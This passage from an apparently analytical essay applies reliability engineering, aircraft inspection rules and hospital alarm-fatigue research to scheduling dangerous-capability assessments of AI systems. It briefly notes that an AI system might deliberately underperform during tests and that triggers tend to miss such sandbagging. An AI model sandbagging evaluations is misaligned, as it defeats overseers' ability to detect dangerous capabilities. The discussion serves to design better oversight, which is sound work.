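When an operator combines cheap tests with expensive ones, each kind has its own square-root rule. Suppose an automated screen costs $20,000 and always catches the same half of crossings, while a full assessment catches them all. If we ignore false alarms, the operator should run the screen about every two weeks. But only the full assessment catches the other half of crossings, so its best interval lengthens only from 2.4 to 3.4 months. If the screen catches 90% of crossings, that interval rises to 7.6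 months. A cheap screen is therefore a good reason to postpone the full assessment only if the operator knows that the screen misses very few crossings.

### When the crossing rate rises

A constant crossing rate suits equipment that fails at random, but it suits a steadily improving system less well. Such a system is very unlikely to cross the threshold while it is far below it, and becomes more likely to cross as it gets close.

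Keller (1974), in *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure*, made this case tractable by treating checks as a continuous flow of n(t) a year. At time t, the checks cost c × n(t) a year. The average lag is half the gap between checks, or 1/(2n(t)), so expected harm costs r(t)h/(2n(t)). The total is lowest when

**n(t) = √(r(t)h/(2c))**

If the crossing rate rises fourfold, the operator should test twice as often. In the running example, if the rate starts at 0.5 a year and doubles annually, the operator should run about 6 assessments in the first year, 8 or 9 in the second and 12 in the third.

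*Inspection Policies* compares Keller's method with the exact schedule for a part whose average life is a little under 450 hours and whose failure rate rises in proportion to its age. In the exact schedule, the gaps between checks shrink from 206 hours for the first to 47 for the fourteenth. With Keller's method, they shrink from 178 to 50, so the first check comes too early, but the later spacing is nearly right.

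The same comparison includes a rule that keeps the chance of a failure in each interval constant. This rule tests too rarely at first and too often later on, although it may sound more cautious because every interval is equally safe. When the failure rate rises fourfold, the rule cuts the interval to a quarter, so its intervals shrink from 246 hours to 34.

Doctors have a related problem in deciding how often to examine patients for diseases that become more common with age. *Surveillance Schedules for Medical Examinations* derives a square-root relationship between a disease's incidence at each age and the best interval between examinations, and applies it to breast cancer.

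### Slower tests or quicker ones

The lag formula can also show whether to replace a quick test with a more thorough one that runs less often. A quick test that runs every three months and catches a fraction b of crossings each time has an average lag of 3(1/b − 1/2) months. A slow test that runs every six months and catches every crossing has an average lag of three months. The lags are equal when b is two-thirds, so switching to the slow test shortens the lag only if the quick one catches fewer than two-thirds of crossings.

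If the slow test catches only 80% of crossings, the quick test has the shorter average lag if it catches more than half. Testing time also adds to the lag. If a perfect slow test takes a month longer to produce a result, its average lag is four months, and the quick test's is shorter if it catches at least 55%.

These figures assume independent misses, which favors the quick test because it is run more often. Suppose instead that the quick test always misses the same kinds of crossing, and that these are discovered some other way only after two years. If the test catches a share s of crossings, its average lag is 1.5s + 24(1 − s) months, which exceeds the perfect slow test's three months whenever s is below 93%. Anthropic lengthened its testing interval from three months to six to give its staff time for better elicitation. It was trying to remove a shared cause of misses, so the higher figure,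 93%, is more relevant.

An operator can also keep the quick test and add the slow one. If the quick test finds half of crossings every three months and the slow test finds the rest every six, the average lag is 2.25 months, which is shorter than with a perfect slow test alone. The operator pays for both, but quick tests are often cheap.

### Estimating the crossing rate

Engineers can estimate r for a valve from records of thousands of similar valves, but an AI operator may have seen only two crossings in four years. That suggests a rate of 0.5 a year, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.06 to 1.8. In the running example, the best testing interval is 6.9 months at the lowest of these rates and 1.3 months at the highest. Because the formula uses the square root of r, a thirtyfold uncertainty in the rate becomes about a fivefold uncertainty in the testing interval, which is still too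 wide to decide between testing monthly and twice a year.

Keller also derived a schedule for cases where the failure probability is unknown. This minimax schedule minimizes the worst-case expected cost. The operator no longer needs r, but the schedule does not use anything the operator does know about when a crossing is likely.

Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, tried to measure how quickly an evaluation of a deployed agent goes out of date. Their agent conducts job interviews by voice and video, and human reviewers scored 2,611 of its interviews between March and August 2026. Zhang and Esposito derived a similar square-root rule for gradual drift, with the drift rate in place of the crossing rate, but they couldn't calculate the best interval because they had no figures for the cost of a round of reviews or of the agent's failures. Instead, they estimated that uncertainty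 about the agent takes about five weeks (95% range 1 to 21) to become as large as the biggest change around any of its updates.

Changes in the measurement can distort such an estimate. Two reviewers who scored the same batches of interviews differed by 0.79 standard deviations. When the stricter one joined, the raw averages became almost flat, even though the agent was improving. An operator that changes its tests or graders between assessments could mistake the change for growth in capability, or miss real growth. The study concerns reliability rather than dangerous skills, so its five-week figure can't be used to estimate the crossing rate of a more hazardous system, but an operator could apply the same method to its own test scores.

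### Harm that comes all at once

The formula assumes that each day a failure stays hidden adds the same expected cost. Berrade and colleagues interpret this daily cost as the expected cost of each emergency that the failed equipment can't handle, multiplied by how often such emergencies occur. For an AI system, an emergency would be a serious attempt at misuse. A harm rate of $100 million a year could mean monthly attempts that cost about $8 million each, or a 1% chance each year of a $10 billion disaster. The formula gives the same testing interval for both, though many people would want more protection against the disaster.

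Safety engineers use another rule for rare emergencies. HSE advises that the rate of emergencies multiplied by the test interval should be far below 1, so that tests usually find a fault before an emergency occurs. A public AI system can easily fail to meet this condition. With one serious attempt a month and an assessment every 2.4 months, the product is 2.4, and there is about a 62% chance that an attempt occurs after the system crosses a capability threshold but before an assessment detects it. To reduce the product to 0.1, the operator would have to run a full assessment every three days.

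Some harm is also irreversible and stops growing soon after it begins. If someone uses a model to work out how to make a weapon and publishes the method, discovering a month later that the model had crossed the threshold doesn't undo the harm. *Suboptimal Poisson checking processes with a bounded loss function* (1997) models a loss that rises with delay up to a limit and then stays constant.

Such a limit can make the best interval very unstable. Suppose a crossing causes a loss of $100 million that builds up evenly over one week. An assessment reduces the loss only if the crossing happened in the previous week, which has a probability of about 1%, and in that case it prevents half the loss on average. It therefore averts about $480,000 of expected harm but costs $1 million, so periodic testing isn't worthwhile at any interval. If the loss is $1 billion, the best interval is about three days.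 With this limit, a tenfold error in the estimated loss can change the recommendation from testing every three days to never testing.

Experts can't complete a full assessment every three days. For harm of this kind, the operator needs a safety buffer, or safeguards already in place when the system crosses a threshold. A buffer can fail too. Stelling and colleagues warn that a jump in capability may be larger than the safeguards can handle by the time a developer notices it.

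### People who know the schedule

Unlike equipment, people can respond to an inspection date. A product team that expects an assessment in June may hold back a major update until July to avoid a delay or an unwelcome result. If the update causes a crossing, the lag is close to the full interval instead of half of it. If this happens every time, the harm doubles for a given interval, and the best interval in the running example falls from 2.4 months to 1.7.

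Random assessment dates wouldn't solve this problem, because the team would still know when an assessment had just finished. The operator could require a new assessment for each major update, but it would also have to catch changes that nobody recorded as updates. The largest shift in the scores of Zhang and Esposito's agent came in late May, seven weeks after the last update to the live version, and they could not tell whether an unlogged change, a delayed effect of that update or a different mix of candidates had caused it.

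## Aircraft inspections by flight hours, calendar and crack growth

The operator of a changing AI system may not know which changes matter, or even that they have happened. Aircraft owners have a similar problem, because cracks and corrosion can grow out of sight. US regulators therefore require an inspection after a set amount of flying or a set period of time, whichever comes first. Aviation engineers also have a method for choosing the interval when damage grows gradually. A 1988 accident showed the danger of an airline tracking the wrong measure of use.

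### Flying hours and calendar months

The US rule for ordinary small aircraft, eCFR's *§ 91.409 Inspections* (2026), requires every aircraft to have had an annual inspection within the previous 12 calendar months. An aircraft that carries passengers for hire, or that an instructor provides for paid lessons, also needs an inspection within its last 100 hours of flying. A school aircraft that flies 600 hours a year will reach the 100-hour limit about every two months, while a charter aircraft that flies 60 hours a year will reach the 12-month limit first.

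An annual inspection also counts as a 100-hour inspection, so it restarts both intervals. A 100-hour inspection restarts the annual interval only if someone authorized to perform annual inspections does the work and records it as an annual. An AI operator could adopt the same distinction, so that a full assessment would restart the calendar whatever prompted it, but a narrow test of one worrying skill would not.

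An aircraft flying to a place that can do the inspection may exceed the 100 hours by up to 10, but the excess is subtracted from the next interval. If it arrives at 108 hours, its next inspection is due at 200, after only 92 more. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, reads this exception narrowly. In a legal interpretation, it concluded that a training aircraft with 0.2 hours left before its inspection would break the rule by making a 1.5-hour local flight, because it wouldn't be travelling to an inspection.

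The deduction stops delays from accumulating. If an owner was ten hours late every time and the count restarted at each inspection, the tenth inspection would come at 1,100 hours. With the deduction, it would come at 1,010. Under such a rule, Anthropic's three-day delay in 2024 would have brought its next deadline forward by three days, and the company could have kept its three-month interval.

Operators of larger aircraft can propose their own inspection programs, with schedules based on flying time, calendar time, number of operations or any combination of these. If they switch programs, they must carry over the time and use the aircraft has already accumulated. An AI company that rewrites its testing policy could do the same, so that the new policy doesn't postpone an assessment by restarting the count.

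### Why one count isn't enough

Metal fatigue comes from repeated loads. An airliner's fuselage stretches slightly as the cabin pressurizes during the climb, then relaxes during the descent. Enough of these cycles can start a crack and make it grow. Corrosion depends more on moisture and time, and it continues while an aircraft is parked. A flight count therefore doesn't measure the corrosion risk to an aircraft that has stood by the sea for two years. Inspecting by calendar alone would treat an aircraft that flies 200 times a year the same as one that flies 2,000 times. According to the FAA's *Damage Tolerance and Fatigue Evaluation of Structure* (2011), manufacturers have to consider fatigue, corrosion and accidental damage for any structure whose failure could be catastrophic.

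The risk from an AI system can also grow both with use and over time. A learning agent may gain abilities through use, so an event trigger can be based on the number of updates or completed tasks. But better prompts and tools can make even an unchanged system more dangerous, and an operator that counted only updates would never reassess it.

### Two chances to find a crack

For large structural parts, engineers can do better than a fixed number of hours. They use an approach called damage tolerance, which assumes that cracks will occur and aims to find them before they become dangerous. FAA's *AC 91-82A* (2011) gives the procedure:

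1. Choose an inspection method and determine the smallest crack it can detect.
2. Calculate the critical size, at which the part would fail under the loads it is required to withstand.
3. Estimate L, the time a crack takes to grow from the detectable size to the critical size.
4. Divide L by a safety factor K of at least 2 to get the interval between inspections.

If a crack takes 12,000 flights to grow from detectable to critical, the airline inspects at least every 6,000, so inspectors will have two chances to find it whenever it becomes detectable. The US Air Force bulletin *EN-SB-08-012 Rev. C* likewise quotes a military standard that puts repeat inspections at or before half the life from detectable to critical damage. AFGROW's *Required Periods Of Safe Damage Growth*, from an Air Force design handbook, explains that the structure must last longer than the planned interval to cover uncertainties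 that analysis and laboratory tests may miss.

If each inspection finds a detectable crack with probability b, and the misses are independent, the chance of finding it in n inspections is

**1 − (1 − b)ⁿ**

| Chance per inspection (b) | Found in two inspections | Found in three | Inspections needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 99% | 99.9% | 2 |
| 0.8 | 96% | 99.2% | 2 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 87.5% | 5 |
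| 0.2 | 36% | 48.8% | 14 |

A safety factor of 2 is adequate only when each inspection is likely to find a crack. In practice, the chance of finding a crack rises as it grows. If the first inspection has a 50% chance of finding it and the second has a 90% chance, the chance that at least one finds it is 95%.

According to the FAA's *Fatigue Management Programs for In-Service Issues* (2012), operators typically report inspections that found nothing as well as those that found cracks, along with the aircraft's time in service. Engineers use both kinds of result to check that the inspection method is as reliable as they assumed.

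A crack between the detectable and critical sizes is like an AI system inside its safety buffer. Suppose a system takes six months to grow through its buffer, and an assessment takes a month to produce a result. To finish two assessments in time, the operator must start one every (6 − 1)/2 = 2.5 months. Anthropic's original 4x testing interval and 6x buffer gave a safety factor of about 1.3 (ln 6 divided by ln 4), which guaranteed one test inside the buffer but not two.

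Some aircraft parts have a backup that can carry the load if they fail. The FAA lets engineers count the backup's remaining life when they set the inspection interval, but only for a limited period, because the backup wears out too and has less life left the later the main part fails. An AI operator that tests less often because it has safeguards should put a similar time limit on that decision, since attackers may learn to get around the safeguards.

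### Aloha Airlines Flight 243

On April 28, 1988, an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 was flying from Hilo to Honolulu at 24,000 feet when about 18 feet of the cabin's skin and structure tore away. The decompression swept a flight attendant overboard and seriously injured eight other people. The crew landed on Maui. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Aloha Airlines, Flight 243, Boeing 737-200, N73711* concludes that the probable cause was the failure of the airline's maintenance program to detect significant fatigue damage and disbonding, the separation of glued layers of skin.

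Aloha scheduled its major structural inspections by flying hours. Its interval was shorter than the one Boeing recommended, which made it look cautious, but Aloha flew short hops between islands. FAA's *Boeing 737-200* reports that the aircraft had made 89,680 flights in 35,496 hours, an average of 24 minutes each. In a letter to the airline, NTSB (1989) compared Aloha's recent rate of flying with the rate Boeing had assumed.

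| | Boeing's recommendation | Aloha's program |
|---|---|---|
| Flying hours between major inspections | 20,000 | 15,000 |
| Pressurization cycles per hour | About 1.5 | About 3 |
| Cycles between major inspections | About 30,000 | About 45,000 |

Aloha's aircraft therefore went through one and a half times as many cycles between inspections as Boeing had planned for, even though the interval was 25% shorter in hours. To stay within 30,000 cycles, the airline would have had to inspect them every 10,000 hours. Some of its flights were too short to pressurize the cabin fully, which reduced the load, but the NTSB found that the aircraft still accumulated cycles faster than the rest of the world's 737s.

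The calendar schedule didn't protect the aircraft either. Aloha took eight years to complete a round of major inspections, the longest period Boeing had allowed for, and the NTSB judged this too long to catch corrosion early. On this early 737, the glue between overlapping sheets of skin was meant to carry the pressurization load. Where the glue failed, moisture got in and corrosion widened the gap. The rivets then had to carry the load, and cracks started at their holes. The joint had weakened with age and cracked under repeated flights, so tracking only years or only flights, however accurately, would have been incomplete. The NTSB recommended a calendar limit for operators that fly few hours and a cycle limit for those that make short flights.

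Aloha's inspectors also missed cracks they could have found. In November 1987, after an FAA directive, they examined another joint on the same aircraft, saw cracks and made two repairs. After the accident, investigators found more cracks between the repairs. They used microscopic marks, which show how far a crack has advanced with each load, to work out that the five largest had grown by less than 0.02 inches since November. These cracks must have been about 0.09 to 0.13 inches long at the time of the inspection, and Aloha's electrical test could reliably detect cracks longer than 0.08 inches. Either nobody had done the test or somebody had done it badly, and the maintenance records didn't mention it.

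Two inspectors had checked the joint independently, but their misses probably had common causes. The formula for two inspections would then overstate their chance of success. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1989) describes a close visual check of about 1,300 rivets, often at night and from scaffolding, by people with little formal training in the technique. It adds that after many rivets without a crack, an inspector naturally begins to expect not to find one.

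Even a perfect inspection in November might not have prevented the accident, because a different joint failed. Boeing had recommended checking all the joints of this type, but the FAA required checks of only the uppermost pair, although airlines had already found cracks in others. An FAA employee testified that the agency had considered which joint was most likely to crack and how much work a wider inspection would involve. An AI operator that tests only for the dangerous skills it thinks most likely to appear also saves work, but it risks missing a dangerous skill it didn't test for.

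A passenger noticed a crack in the fuselage as she boarded that day, but she didn't tell the crew. User reports could be a useful event trigger for AI systems too, provided that users know what to report and somebody reads the reports.

### Choosing what to count

AI operators could easily repeat Aloha's mistake. An operator that tests every 2.4 months and expects one update a day is allowing for about 73 updates between assessments. If updates come every five hours, as at Cursor, the same interval covers about 350. The number of updates may also be the wrong measure if a few large updates bring most of the capability growth, or if an agent learns mainly through its notes.

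The best count is the one that predicts capability most closely. To find it, an operator can regularly run a short automated test and plot the scores against several candidates, such as updates, completed tasks, training compute and days since the last assessment. If scores rise with completed tasks but hardly at all with time, the event trigger should count tasks. The operator should repeat the comparison whenever the system moves to a new kind of work, because the best count may change. Boeing's assumption about flight length, for example, was reasonable for most airlines but wrong for Aloha.

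A calendar trigger is still useful because it limits the damage if the operator has chosen the wrong quantity to count or if the logs are incomplete.

### What a combined scheme costs

The reliability example assumes 0.5 crossings a year, $1 million per assessment and $100 million in harm for each year that a crossing goes unnoticed. If the calendar is the only trigger, the best interval between assessments is 0.2 years. This costs $10 million a year, half for assessments and half in expected harm.

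Now add an event trigger that catches 75% of crossings at once. Only 0.125 crossings a year are left for the calendar to find. Since this is a quarter of the original rate, the best interval doubles to 0.4 years, or 4.8 months. The yearly costs are:

- $2.5 million for scheduled assessments
- $2.5 million in expected harm from the crossings that the trigger misses
- about $0.4 million for the assessments that follow true alarms
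- $1 million for each false alarm

The total is about $5.4 million plus the cost of false alarms, so the trigger saves money if it produces fewer than about 4.6 false alarms a year. More generally, if the trigger catches a share s of crossings, the best calendar interval is the original interval divided by √(1 − s).

| Share of crossings caught by the trigger | Best calendar interval | Yearly cost before false alarms | False alarms a year at break-even |
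|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 months | $10.0M | – |
| 50% | 3.4 months | $7.3M | 2.7 |
| 75% | 4.8 months | $5.4M | 4.6 |
| 90% | 7.6 months | $3.6M | 6.4 |

These figures assume that every assessment gives an immediate and correct answer, that the crossing rate is constant, and that the crossings the trigger misses are no worse than the others. They also assume that the trigger costs nothing to run; each $1 million a year spent on monitoring would lower the break-even point by one false alarm. Finally, they assume that a false alarm costs only the price of the assessment and does not affect how seriously staff take the next one.

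The calculation also assumes that an assessment after an alarm doesn't restart the calendar. With four false alarms a year, the operator would run 6.5 assessments a year, not counting those after true alarms. If each full assessment restarted the calendar, as an annual aircraft inspection does, and the false alarms came at random, that number would fall to about five. The operator would skip the least useful scheduled assessments, those that came soon after another one. False alarms would then be less wasteful, so the trigger could be set to allow more of them.

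The operator needs to be fairly sure that the trigger works before doubling the calendar interval from 0.2 to 0.4 years. The change saves $1.25 million a year if the trigger catches 75% of crossings, but costs $2.5 million a year if it catches none. If these are the only two possibilities, the longer interval is worthwhile when the chance that the trigger catches nothing is below one in three. An operator with a new trigger could keep the old interval for a year or two, at a modest cost, and use the scheduled assessments to count the crossings the trigger misses. Because there are too few crossings for this count to be enough, it would also need to test the trigger on models known to be dangerous.

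### Where the comparison with cracks fails

Engineers can use damage tolerance only if they can predict crack growth precisely enough to schedule inspections that will find a crack in time, according to Sassofia's *Guidelines for the Development of a Supplementary Structural Inspection Programme* (2026), which reproduces European guidance. They get the growth rates by loading metal samples and whole structures in laboratories, using records of the loads aircraft meet in service.

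Nobody has a comparable laboratory measurement for dangerous capabilities. Developers can extend past trends, but trends change, as the one in METR's time-horizon estimates did. If capabilities start growing through the safety buffer twice as fast, a safety factor of 2 falls to 1, and the developer has one chance to catch the system instead of two. An AI system might also perform badly on purpose during a test, a problem that crack inspections don't have.

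In some ways AI is closer to corrosion, for which the FAA accepts inspection schedules justified mainly by comparison with what has worked before. But that comparison relies on decades of experience with similar aircraft, and AI operators don't have comparable experience.

Aviation's method has failed where damage didn't grow smoothly. On the Aloha aircraft, many small cracks along a row of rivets quickly joined into a long one, so the damage went from detectable to critical much faster than a single crack would have. Engineers had also left the thin fuselage skin out of a special inspection program because they expected any large crack to open an obvious flap and release the pressure safely. An AI system could similarly combine several harmless-looking skills into a dangerous one, and an operator that expects to notice this in ordinary use may be wrong.

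The FAA no longer lets manufacturers rely on inspections alone for structures prone to this kind of cracking. They must show, with evidence from full-scale fatigue tests, how many flights or hours the aircraft can complete before such damage becomes likely. Nobody may fly it beyond that limit without new evidence. While the tests are running, the limit is half the cycles the test structure has completed. An AI operator could imitate this by giving an isolated copy of a learning agent twice as much experience as the public version has had, then assessing the copy. That would provide some warning, but the copy would learn from simulated users, who might not teach it what real users teach the public version.

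The missed crossings are a more serious problem for the combined scheme. An event trigger is most likely to catch gradual growth in skills the operator already measures, and most likely to miss a sudden jump, an unexpected skill or deliberate underperformance, which may well do more harm. If the missed 25% of crossings account for half of the harm, the best calendar interval is 3.4 months instead of 4.8, and the trigger is worthwhile only if it raises fewer than about 2.5 false alarms a year. If they account for all of the harm, the trigger has no value and the operator should keep assessing every 2.4 months.

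## Hospital monitor alarms and the cost of false alarms

The estimates for the combined scheme left out how false alarms affect the people who have to respond. People tend to respond more slowly or less often after many alarms that need no action. Hospital researchers call this alarm fatigue and have measured both the alarms and the responses in detail.

### A month of alarms in intensive care

Monitors in an intensive care unit track heart rhythm, blood pressure, breathing and oxygen, and raise an alarm when a reading looks abnormal. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm for 31 days in five units, with 77 beds in total, at the University of California, San Francisco. The monitors produced 2.56 million alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 were audible, or 187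 a day for each occupied bed, about one every eight minutes.

Four nurse scientists then checked 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm against the recorded signals and judged 88.8% of them false. One patient accounted for 45% of these alarms because the monitor kept failing to detect weak heartbeats, so the overall rate is a poor guide to the rate for a typical patient. But even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the others were false too.

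Many true alarms needed no treatment either. Excluding one patient whose implanted device stopped each episode, there were 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and sometimes fatal heart rhythm. Only 12 episodes lasted the 30 seconds at which guidelines call for treatment, and all 12 were life-threatening.

Some of the burden came from settings nobody had adjusted. A patient with a long-standing irregular heartbeat had an average heart rate of 130 to 135, but the alarm limit was set at 130. The monitor raised 211 alarms an hour over six days. Raising the limit to 150 would have prevented many of them.

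Ignoring alarms can be fatal. Drew and colleagues describe a 2010 case in which a patient's heart stopped after several low-heart-rate alarms that nobody working on the unit remembered hearing. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

### How quickly nurses respond

Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 patients at a children's hospital. They counted an alarm as actionable if it led, or should have led, to treatment or a bedside consultation. Only 12.9% of alarms about patients' conditions were actionable in intensive care, and 1% on an ordinary ward.

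The researchers then timed responses to potentially critical alarms that sounded while no staff were in the room. They grouped the response times by how many non-actionable alarms the same patient had set off in the previous two hours.

| Unit | Earlier non-actionable alarms | Time to answer half of alarms | Time to answer 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 0–29 | 1.6 minutes | 8.0 minutes |
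| Intensive care | 30–79 | 6.3 | 17.8 |
| Intensive care | 80 or more | 16.0 | 28.4 |
| Ward | 0–29 | 9.8 | 17.8 |
| Ward | 30–79 | 11.6 | 22.4 |
| Ward | 80 or more | 8.3 | 57.6 |

In intensive care, the typical response took ten times as long. On the ward, the median response time hardly changed, but the slowest quarter of responses took nearly an hour or more after heavy exposure. An average response time could hide that kind of deterioration.

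The study was small, and the busiest intensive care group contained only 27 alarms. It also couldn't adjust for workload or severity of illness. A very sick child may set off more alarms and give the nurse more urgent things to do, which would slow responses even without alarm fatigue. All filming took place during the day on weekdays, and four nurses said they had responded faster because they were on camera.

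A larger study at the same hospital reflects better on the nurses. *Study: These factors impact nurse response time to bedside monitor alarms*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that only 50 of 11,745 alarms in 551 hours of video were actionable. The adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes. But *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, from Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, reports that nurses answered the actionable alarms in under a minute on average. The hospital takes this as a sign that nurses were highly skilled at predicting which alarms would matter.

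So some of what looks like alarm fatigue may be sensible triage. Researchers still find the two hard to separate, partly because few of them measure how quickly staff respond. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* (Michels, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 32 publications and found no agreed definition of alarm fatigue. The most common way to measure it was a staff questionnaire.

### Looser settings and missed events

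A hospital can reduce alarms by widening the limits or by sounding the alarm only if an abnormal reading lasts. Warakomska, Bachman and Wilinska (2019), in *Evaluation of two SpO2 alarm strategies during automated FiO2 control*, tested both changes together on 21 newborns. Under the tight settings, the alarm sounded when blood oxygen had been just outside the target range for 30 seconds. The loose settings widened the limits by about two percentage points at each end and extended the delay to 90 seconds. Each baby switched between the two settings every 24 hours.

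The looser settings cut the median from 5.2 alarms an hour to 1.6, and the babies spent no more time at dangerously high or low oxygen levels. However, 11 of the 14 episodes in which oxygen stayed too high for at least three minutes happened under the looser settings. Fourteen episodes are too few to establish a difference, but a slower alarm would be expected to prolong such episodes.

These babies were also on ventilators that adjusted their oxygen automatically, so a late alarm did less harm than it would have if a nurse had made every adjustment. Similarly, an AI operator with effective safeguards already running can accept a less sensitive trigger.

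A trial of a different device, an alarm that sounds when a patient gets up, had a less certain result. Pu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment*, asked 18 Australian hospital wards to reduce or stop using these alarms. Before the trial, a committee decided that the alarms would justify their costs only if they prevented at least 2 falls per 1,000 patient days.

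Reducing the alarms narrowly passed this test, with an upper confidence limit of just under 2 additional falls. The limit for stopping them altogether was 3.68, so the trial couldn't rule out an unacceptable increase. Wards kept to their assigned level of use only some of the time, which may have made any harm look smaller than it was. Those told to stop had no alarms in 29 of 45 monthly checks.

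An AI operator that wants a less sensitive trigger could also decide beforehand how many additional misses it would accept. Testing the trigger on models already known to be dangerous would be only a rough check. Even if it caught all 30 models in such a test, the upper 95% confidence limit on its miss rate for similar models would be almost 10%.

Newer research hasn't settled whether hospitals can safely cut alarms. Ong, Vidanes and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units*, found reports of fewer false alarms and faster responses, but little direct evidence about patient safety.

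### When responses match reliability

People may respond to an alarm more or less often depending on how often it proves true. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students answered alarms at roughly the rate at which they expected them to be true, a pattern psychologists call probability matching. The other 10% tended to answer all of them or none.

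It creates a problem for any alarm about a rare event. Let p be the share of periods that contain a crossing, s the trigger's sensitivity, and f its probability of a false alarm in a period without one. The share of alarms that are true is

**ps/(ps + (1 − p)f)**

When the probability p of a crossing is small, even a low false-alarm rate f can produce more false alarms than true ones. If staff respond to the same share of alarms as are true, the proportion of crossings they follow up is that share multiplied by s, the probability that a crossing triggers an alarm.

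Suppose an AI system crosses a capability threshold in 2% of periods. Trigger A has 90% sensitivity and a 10% false alarm rate, while trigger B has 70% sensitivity and a 2% false alarm rate. An assessment costs $1 million and detects any crossing that has occurred, and each detection averts a $100 million loss.

| | Trigger A | Trigger B |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms per 100 periods | 11.6 | 3.4 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 16% | 42% |
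| Crossings detected if staff follow up every alarm | 90% | 70% |
| Crossings detected if follow-up matches reliability | 14% | 29% |
| Net gain per period with full follow-up | $1.68M | $1.37M |
| Net gain per period with matching | $0.26M | $0.57M |

A is the better trigger if the operator follows up every alarm, but with matching, B detects twice as many crossings as A. In that case, the alarms ignored under A cost the operator about $1.4 million per period, while assessing every false alarm would have cost $98,000. Assessments can therefore be a small part of what false alarms cost.

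Matching is also a mistake on these figures. An assessment is worthwhile whenever the chance of a crossing is above 1%, and each of A's alarms indicates a 16% chance, so staff should follow up all of them, even though five out of six are false. Matching also does worse in choice experiments. *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy* gives the example of two buttons, one of which pays out 70% of the time and the other 30%. Always pressing the better button wins 70% of the time, while matching wins 58%.

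That paper also disputes that people match by default, so the 14% and 29% shouldn't be taken as forecasts. The students in the alarm experiment never faced alarms as unreliable as A's. *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (Bliss, 1993) reports that the urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the other task modestly changed how often they responded. People who believe an alarm could mean a catastrophe might respond more often than its reliability alone would predict.

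A detects more crossings than B only if staff follow up its alarms at least 78% as often as B's, so the choice between them doesn't depend on exact matching. If staff investigate every alarm from B but only three-quarters of those from A, B detects more crossings.

### When alarms come once a month

The people who interpret automated test results and decide whether to halt a deployment can tire, but they would face far fewer alarms than nurses do. At one alarm a month, an AI team would take more than 15 years to receive as many as one intensive care bed produces in a day. Noise and constant interruption are therefore unlikely to wear the team down.

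The team could still learn to distrust the alarm. Suppose the team monitors enough systems to get one alarm a month. The chance that the first six alarms are all false is 36% with trigger A and 4% with trigger B. After six months of assessments that find nothing, the team and its managers may start looking for reasons to skip the next one.

Staff at an AI company would also have a stronger motive than a nurse to dismiss an alarm. A nurse can often check one by looking through a window. A full assessment of an AI system costs perhaps $1 million and occupies scarce experts for weeks, and if the alarm proves correct, the company may have to restrict its product. Staff could therefore dismiss an alarm to avoid the assessment and its consequences, even if they were not tired of alarms.

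An AI team would also have little chance to develop the nurses' skill at picking out the important alarms. Nurses see thousands of alarms and usually learn within minutes whether the patient needed help. An AI team might see 12 a year and learn weeks later whether each was true, from an assessment that can be wrong. If the team ignores an alarm, it may never find out.

Rare alarms can also get lost among common ones. An operator that monitors individual conversations for misuse may receive many alerts a day, a workload much closer to a hospital's. If capability alarms go to the same people through the same message queue, staff fatigued by the daily alerts could overlook the monthly alarm. A separate channel with a named person in charge would reduce this risk.

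None of this is direct evidence about AI oversight. The hospital studies observed nurses, and the laboratory experiments used students with little at stake. OpenAI's quick response to Astra shows that a company can act on a serious result, but it is little evidence of how staff would respond after ten false alarms.

### Making alarms worth answering

Monitors can reduce false alarms by checking a second signal before alerting staff. Drew and colleagues found that in 91% of false alarms for a stopped heart, at least one of the seven available heart traces showed a clear heartbeat, so a monitor that used all seven could have avoided most of those alarms.

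In the example, suppose an automated check with the same 90% sensitivity and 10% false-alarm probability follows each alarm from trigger A. If the errors are independent, the pair catches 81% of crossings and gives a false alarm in 1% of periods without a crossing. About 62% of the confirmed alarms are true. Even if staff respond to only that share of confirmed alarms, they detect 50% of crossings, more than with trigger A or B alone.

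This gain depends on the second signal failing for different reasons than the first. In one of the hospital cases, movement such as toothbrushing probably disturbed six of the seven heart traces and the breathing signal, so several readings seemed to support the same false alarm. If the check in the example repeats half of A's false alarms, only 25% of confirmed alarms are true and detection under matching drops to 20%. An AI operator should therefore not use a second test built from similar tasks to confirm a high score on a coding test.

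Waiting briefly is another way to confirm an alarm, but the delay must leave time to act. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* reports that 87% of 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit lasted 30 seconds or less. In San Francisco, waiting ten seconds would have removed 85% of the true ventricular tachycardia alarms. Waiting 30 seconds would have removed about half of the remaining 25, but the 12 episodes that lasted that long were all cardiac arrests. Drew and colleagues considered a 30-second delay too extreme.

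An AI operator can usually wait longer than hospital staff before acting on an alarm. If an unnoticed threshold crossing costs $100 million a year and 16% of alarms are true, waiting one day costs about $42,000 on average. Spending that to repeat an automated test is worthwhile if the repeat has a reasonable chance of avoiding a needless $1 million assessment.

Operators can also match their response to the strength of the signal, as in OpenAI's two-stage tests. A weak signal might prompt a repeat test, and a stronger one might prompt a day of expert review. A confirmed signal might prompt a full assessment, with updates frozen until it finishes. Each level needs a definite action, or staff will learn to ignore the lower ones.

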